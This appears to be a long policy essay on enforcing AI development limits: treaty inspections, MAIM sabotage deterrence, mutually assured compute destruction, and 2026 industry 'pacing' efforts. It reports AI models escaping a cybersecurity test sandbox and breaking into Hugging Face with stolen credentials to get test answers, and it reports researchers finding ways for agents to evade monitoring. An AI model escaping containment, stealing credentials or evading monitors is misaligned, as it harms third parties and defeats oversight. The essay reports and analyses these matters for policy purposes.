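The draft MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues authorises every step from a complaint to a military attack. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

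If the Council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a state should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks has to announce its targets, its reasons and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

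| Response | Who can order it under the MIRI agreement | Main cost to the state that responds | What remains after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Any member | Almost none | A quarrel |
| Challenge inspection | The United States and China together | It may expose an intelligence source | Inspectors have seen some secrets |
| Closer monitoring or loss of chips | The United States and China together | Almost none | The owner has lost time and income |
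| Sanctions and a cut-off of chips | Any member | Lost trade | Lost sales and less trust |
| Cyber sabotage | Any member with credible evidence | Retaliation in kind | Damaged equipment and a rival with a grievance |
| Attack on data centres | Any member with credible evidence | Possible war | Deaths and losses that nobody can reverse |

This procedure would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China. These two make up the Council and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council. In a dispute between them, the accuser would soon have to choose between sanctions and sabotage without an inspection to settle the facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, avoids this problem because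 an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

Withholding benefits would also work best on smaller states. Under either plan, a country that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips, and under Plan A it could also lose access to the best models and its share of the wealth. The United States and China build their own models, and the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects ordinary diplomatic pressure, such as tariffs, in lesser disputes between the two.

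These penalties might stop minor breaches. But in the earlier example, deterring a cheater who hoped to gain 1,000 and had a 50% chance of being caught took a penalty of 960. No tariff is nearly that large, so deterring a bid for superintelligence depends on the most violent responses.

Scher and colleagues cite three precedents for sabotage and military strikes: Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010; the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it obstructed weapons inspectors; and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. In each case the target had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the attackers. The precedents show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but they provide little evidence about whether the United States and China would attack each other.

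### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think states would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

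Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state would fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so it would disable the project before the rival could finish. Because every government can foresee this, none would dare make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists, because frontier AI needs large data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect.

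The sabotage would begin with secret interference, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, a state could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to make this deterrence more stable. Governments would discuss which projects would provoke them and the order in which they would escalate. They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals could not disable them. Inspections and joint off-switches could later replace some of the spying and sabotage.

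MAIM's proponents reject a moratorium that relies on voluntary restraint. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. MAIM could therefore enforce a treaty or replace one. The Protective Actions in the MIRI agreement are much the same idea, but governed by rules.

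### Where to draw the line, and whether sabotage would work

AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could therefore advance in steps too small to justify attacking it. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months of 2026, and at no point in that rise was there an obvious reason for war.

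Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the latest point at which a state could react. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

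Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in regular talks, and early acts of minor sabotage would show where those limits were. This is a fair answer about a deliberate challenge, but it is less helpful for gradual automation, where a government might cross the line without knowing it.

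MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering compute in one place, both of which outsiders can observe. A treaty could set such a line. If both governments had agreed on a cap of 10^24 FLOP, neither could later say it didn't know what the other would treat as a breach.

The critics also doubt that sabotage could stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney note that a government could put its data centres underground, spread training across many sites or rebuild what it lost. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. Michael Mazarr of RAND goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and says that neither country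 could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They add that MAIM only has to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until governments can agree on something more reliable.

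Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that defies a threat of sabotage ends up little worse off than one that obeys, because both lose their projects. In the detection formula, with a prize of 1,000, reducing the cheater's penalty from 60 to zero raises the required chance of stopping it from 92% to 98%. That chance covers both detecting the project and sabotaging it successfully. To deter a cheater with a lower chance of stopping it, a state would have to threaten more than the project itself, which brings it closer to war.

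### Hair triggers and nuclear weapons

Mazarr fears that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would search the other's research for signs of a breakthrough, knowing that it might have to attack before the evidence was clear. MAIM depends on striking first, whereas neither superpower gained by doing so during the Cold War, because each could retaliate even after a surprise attack.

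The threat of an attack could also speed up the project it was meant to stop. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, echoes Tan's finding that each side may deploy an unsafe system to avoid coming second. A government that expected an attack would have another reason to hurry, since nobody could sabotage the project once it succeeded.

An attack on data centres might lead to nuclear war even if neither side wanted one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack would be more dangerous than a cyberattack. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American officers who saw one coming would have to guess what it carried. China therefore has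 few options between a cyberattack, which might not do enough damage, and a missile attack, which could look like the start of a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even without such a doctrine. Still, they propose that governments prepare such attacks and leave their own data centres exposed to them. Delaney's list of measures for supporters of MAIM includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it. That weakness would also make models easier to steal, which could undermine another aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, keeping powerful AI away from terrorists.

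Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM would delay American development by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then attack hard enough to cause such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. A reader of his essay put the chance that China would use milder forms of sabotage at 95% and the chance of direct strikes at 20%. These are guesses, but they fit the general difficulty that the most believable attacks are also the least likely to stop a project.

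Mazarr would have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would have the United States protect, disperse and hide its data centres in case China broke the promise. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would let one side dominate. If he is right, there is little reason to risk a war over AI. But his approach would be hard to combine with a slowdown or a moratorium, because hidden and fortified data centres would be harder to inspect and harder to attack as punishment for a breach.

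### Putting data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A aims to make punishment quicker and less likely to start a war. It proposes that the United States and China each make its new data centres easy for the other to destroy, an arrangement Kokotajlo and colleagues call mutually assured compute destruction.

One way to do this is for each country to build its new data centres near the other's territory. The United States might build in Mongolia, on China's border, and China might build in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's data centres, and Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. Either way, the owner would lose the computing power without missile strikes near Washington or Beijing.

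The other way is to build the threat into the chips. Each country's chips would stop running unless they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods, because some politicians would distrust a switch they couldn't see and others would refuse to build in Mongolia.

The host countries would have to agree too. Kokotajlo thinks several would volunteer in return for money, part ownership or the ability to see what the data centres were doing. The hosts would also gain power over the deal, because they could destroy the data centres on their territory.

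This arrangement answers some of the objections to MAIM. Each side would know where the targets were and could reach them, and both would have consented to the threat in advance. But the published plan says little about how to decide when to carry out the threat. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute but contains no actual decision procedures.

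### Davidson's three tests

Tom Davidson says in an essay for Forethought that mutually assured compute destruction can work only if the wronged side detects a breach quickly and is willing and able to destroy the cheater's compute quickly.

Detection has to be quick because the compute overhang could shorten an intelligence explosion to weeks or less. A cheater could also copy its model and new methods to a safe place before the data centres were lost, and start the next race with a lead. Davidson worries that a cheater could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. He suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse that work, although some would need to study the same flaws to fix them.

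Destruction could fail if the cheater had secretly disabled the switches in its chips, or if it flew in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would therefore bar each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres and from the countries that host them.

Suppose a cheater stood to gain a prize of 1,000 but would lose 960 if its data centres were destroyed. A 50% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. That chance is the product of the chances that the wronged side detects the breach, chooses to act and succeeds in destroying the data centres. If detection and destruction each have a 90% chance of success, both succeed 81% of the time, so the wronged side would have to be at least 62% likely to act.

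### Why the wronged side might not act

Davidson thinks willingness to punish is the hardest test, and a comparison with nuclear deterrence shows why. The United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would retaliate, so fear of retaliation prevents the forbidden act. Under Plan A, the forbidden act is secret or reckless AI development, and an attack is the punishment for it. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy China's. Fear of retaliation would therefore discourage the punishment and protect the cheater.

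A state that discovers cheating on an AI deal still has its whole economy to lose, so it risks more by retaliating than the victim of a nuclear attack, which has already lost most of what it was trying to protect.

Suppose China thinks an American superintelligence would do it 100 units of harm, and losing its own new data centres would do it 30. It is 80% sure that the United States is cheating and thinks that destroying the American data centres has a 90% chance of stopping the project. Destroying them prevents an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 units, which is more than 30, so China does it. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

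| Situation | Expected loss that acting prevents | Cost of acting | Does China act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China responds at once | 72 | 30 | Yes |
| A delay lets the project copy out its work, so destruction has only a 30% chance of stopping it | 24 | 30 | No |
| China's economy has come to depend on its data centres | 72 | 80 | No |
| China is only 30% sure of the breach | 27 | 30 | No |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the three tests are connected. Slow detection makes destroying computing power less useful, so the wronged side is less willing to accept the consequences of doing it.

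Economic growth would make punishing a breach more economically damaging every year. Davidson notes that destroying data centres alone wouldn't be enough, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace them. Plan A would therefore put the factories and robots in zones that the other side could also destroy. By the late 2030s, punishing a breach could mean losing most of the physical economy. The threat would become more frightening, because the cheater would have more to lose, but also less believable. Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

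The threat would also be less believable from China than from the United States. China would return to its old disadvantage in compute and lose most of its gains if it punished an American breach, whereas the United States would recover its old lead by punishing a Chinese breach. The arrangement is therefore weakest against cheating by the United States, the country more likely to be ahead.

Kokotajlo agrees that the harm would be huge and says this is intentional. If the harm were small, governments would threaten destruction over every trade dispute. He wants a state to find it worthwhile only when it believes it is about to lose everything, and he expects it to act then.

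Kokotajlo also describes how the threat could fail. After several years, a new American president who favours AI might approve a push to superintelligence because of real progress in alignment. Other governments would doubt the evidence but think that things would probably be fine, so they wouldn't carry out the threat and wreck their economies over a smaller risk. He still thinks this would be better than the present race, because the world would have had years to prepare and other governments would hold back only if they judged the danger to be modest.

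His defence is convincing when a bid to dominate the world is obvious. But a government that wanted to cheat would try to look like the president in his example, and the other governments might misjudge the danger. The extra compute would then leave them less time to correct the mistake than they would have had without the deal.

### Reaction time and false alarms

How fast a state has to respond depends on how long an intelligence explosion would take. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for talks and for sabotage that starts small. In its critique, MIRI treats a much faster explosion as plausible.

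Under the MIRI agreement, six days could pass between a complaint and an inspection, even if the Council agreed at once. That would be less than 2% of an intelligence explosion that took a year, but 40% of one that took 15 days, Davidson's figure for a collapse of Plan A in 2033. His figure for 2040 is 14 hours, so that explosion would be over long before the inspectors arrived. Both figures may be too low, as a reader of the Forethought essay argued, but even an explosion lasting a few weeks would make a slow procedure useless.

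Plan A's public research logs would save time, but governments would still have to agree on how to interpret them. Davidson warns that a few days of deliberation could be fatal, and suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without waiting for human approval.

Automatic punishment would be believable because no leader could back out, but it would also remove the chance for a person to notice a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly dismissed a satellite warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. If the United States and China each had an automatic system with a 1% chance a year of striking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken strike over ten years would be about 18%. If the victim's system then struck back, both countries would lose their data centres.

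A mistaken attack under MAIM could do less damage at first. If a state wrongly sabotaged a training run, the developer could go back to an earlier copy of the model and lose perhaps a few weeks. But the victim might not know who had attacked it or why, and might take the damage as the beginning of a larger attack. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the victim would know at once who was responsible, but the damage would be far greater.

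A worried government could use the encrypted messages to switch off its rival's data centres for a few days while inspectors investigated. This would destroy nothing if engineers designed the chips to restart when the messages resumed. The rival would probably do the same in return, and both economies would suffer, but the chips would run again after a false alarm. Because a shutdown would do much less harm than destroying the chips, it would be a more believable threat. It would fail against a cheater that had secretly disabled the switches, so bombing or seizure would have to remain available.

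### Three or more capable states

Both schemes become less stable when more than two states can build superintelligence or sabotage those who try. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Russia would also have few data centres to lose to retaliation, so its threats would be more believable and its mistakes more dangerous. If sabotage were secret, the United States might blame China for a Russian attack.

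The difficulty with mutually assured compute destruction is where to put a third party's data centres. Davidson imagines a case in which Europe catches up and might place some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European project alone and would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within its reach. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States couldn't stop them.

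Placing every data centre where all the states could strike it would solve that problem but make mistaken strikes more likely. If each state had a 1% chance a year of striking in error, the chance of at least one mistaken strike over ten years would rise from 18% with two states to about 39% with five. Requiring two states to agree before a strike would make mistakes much rarer, but a cheater could then protect itself by persuading enough of the others to stay out. Even states that were sure of the breach would have a reason to stay out, since those that struck would be the most likely to lose their own data centres in return.

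## The AI companies' attempt to slow down in 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI, but in 2026 the companies that build it began asking for limits, and Anthropic delayed some of its own work. Their behavior is the best evidence so far of how much competitors will slow down when nobody can force them to.

### The warnings of June and July

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote the appeal (Quartz, 2026). They warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. The world, they wrote, should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Semafor).

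They gave few details of how a pause would work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that they pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The main agreement, signed in 1987, got rid of a whole class of American and Soviet missiles under on-site inspection. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it.

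On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two models escaped a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials to get the test answers. Axios names Modal Labs as a second victim.

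Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, so a regulator relying on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the attack late.

OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its training. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models may have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had promised to stop development until it had better controls, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

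### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that popularized the term "pacing", appeared a week later, on 28 July. It soon had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that automated research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

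The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By that evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that used LinkedIn for workforce sizes. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

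The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not say what the tools should be, what level of danger would justify using them or who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought it badly understated the danger. He said that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at either 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge with such a chance of collapse. He also thought the references to security and oversight made the problem sound more ordinary than it is, since neither would help much once AI was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the statement's vagueness, because many of the signatories would not have signed a call to stop.

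### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do enormous damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

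Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He believes current models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the objection that safety researchers need more capable systems to study, and Amodei's view partly answers it. He proposed three steps and said companies did not have to take them strictly in order.

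| Step | What it would involve | Status in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get continuing access to each frontier company, much like an employee's | Anthropic committed to it |
| Coordination in democracies | Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | A proposal that needed government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | A proposal that depended on verification |

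Anthropic's one firm commitment would not by itself slow AI development, because evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down only if it has made one. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning.

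### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a private promise between OpenAI and Google to hold back better models could count as such an agreement. Concern for safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court did not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

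A company can still slow down alone, and several companies can jointly ask Congress to restrict them all. Congress could impose the same limit on every company or exempt some agreements from the law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's help.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". This suspicion has some historical basis. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. A broad exemption might similarly let AI companies agree to put off expensive safety work. A limit set by Congress would avoid this danger, though the companies would still lobby over its terms.

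### What had slowed by December

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its first real delays, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to pass. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a safety incident. It said it would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

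The delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, smaller experiments are continuing and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, which could slow it for longer than the postponement will.

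*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. The pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't necessarily slow research, because a company can use a model internally without selling it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model.

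The most novel measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets an initial period of 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend it.

Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the time they lose depends on how much better the new one is. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would multiply it by 2.5. In a 14-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model would multiply the speed by ten, they lose 11.2 days. With a 90-day wait, the losses would be 18 and 72 days. The rule therefore slows research only a little while progress is steady and much more if an intelligence explosion is beginning, as a sensible speed limit would.

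In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too short. He calculates that if AI is six generations from escaping human control, 14-day waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. The longer waits that Amodei wants in law would then add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he hopes for. Both figures are upper limits because they assume research stops completely during each wait.

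### Evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic kept its September promise on evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

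This access has already been useful. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that two outside researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors these runs for its most capable models. But a company can still limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

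Evaluators who work inside several companies could also help enforce a common limit. METR, for example, could in principle tell the government whether Anthropic and OpenAI were both keeping to it, without passing either company's secrets to the other.

The US government has asked for similar checks in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers AI in general, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January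 2027. None of these deadlines requires a company to train or release models more slowly.

| Measure | Who had adopted it by early December | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | All training and releases |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Smaller-scale research |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Anthropic | Research with older models |
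| Safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies, by 31 December | All training and releases |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nobody; Amodei proposes it as law | Research with older models |

The government had already caused delays before this. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders are a poor model for a lasting policy because the government gave companies few rules and little explanation, but they show that it can delay a product quickly.

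### Where there was no slowdown

The companies kept introducing stronger models throughout the autumn. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI was still releasing GPT-5.6 in July, but by November its GPT-6.2 Astra was in second place. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026).

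Companies trained these models weeks or months before releasing them, so a slowdown that began in November might not show up in releases until well into 2027. But more direct evidence supports the same conclusion. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reports. The day before Amodei announced his delays, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

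A six-week delay at one company barely slows the industry if others are close behind. Suppose three companies would each finish an equally powerful model in June. If one of them waits six weeks, the other two still finish theirs in June. A delay by the leader has a larger effect, but only until the second company catches up. This is the main limit of voluntary pacing and the reason Amodei wants a law.

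### Asking for limits while racing

Many critics think Anthropic is helping to create the danger it describes. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including accelerationists and safety researchers, who probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

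Amodei replies that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry by showing that good practices are compatible with success, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The spread of embedded evaluators is some evidence for his theory, since OpenAI adopted them within about two months of Anthropic's promise. But giving evaluators access takes a company little time. The pretraining delay will be a harder test, because a rival that copied it would have to slow its own development.

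Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that even the standards Anthropic is trying to spread are far too low, so spreading them does not justify a faster race. Häggström wants the companies to stop at once, whatever their competitors do, and to use the decision to alert the public. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. They therefore disagree partly about how large the risk is, and partly about whether one company's exit would persuade others to follow or merely give them the lead.

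Regulation could also protect the largest companies, because they can most easily afford auditors, tests and lawyers. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, so a small company training a modest one would escape most of the cost. The waiting period might even help a challenger keep catching up while the leader waited to use its newest model. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' legal liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request either. Mandatory evaluations would still burden a new company that reached the frontier, so Congress would have to set the threshold for the rules carefully.

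### A pause only if China joins

American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China. Anthropic's delay poses little danger at present, because no other American company has postponed a model. Even if all of them stopped for six weeks, they would lose only about a quarter of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. A 90-day wait for each new generation of models would be more serious if Chinese companies did not observe it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills on export controls and chip security.

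On 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, he said he would support a complete pause only under a verifiable global agreement that included China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low", but added "we should try".

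The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a verified global agreement would remove that concern. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would still apply, which may be why he remains lukewarm about such an agreement. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubts it would last. He prefers national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one.

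The United States can impose export controls and limits on distillation without China's consent, but these measures could make a later agreement harder to reach if Chinese leaders came to see American talk of safety as a way to keep China behind. Even if China agreed to a pause tomorrow, nobody could yet meet Amodei's condition, because engineers are still developing the equipment that would verify the pause.

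## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The two governments are far from the verified agreement that Amodei wants, but they talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to Bessent, they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

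### Three summits and two sets of records

Trump's visit to Beijing, from 13 to 15 May, was the first to China by an American president in nine years. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with moving the two countries toward a more pragmatic dialogue on AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes tensions around the visit, including recent American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful the new channels for consultation would be.

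They had some reason for doubt. American and Chinese officials had held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, but had not held a second.

On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for the Washington summit. Bessent said the meeting focused on trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry soon announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, apparently referring to this meeting. Having trade negotiators handle AI makes it easier to exchange chips for promises about safety. It also means that tariff disputes can disrupt the AI talks, the kind of link that McDonnell advises against.

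After the Washington summit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both lists. The table compares these passages and also includes the two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
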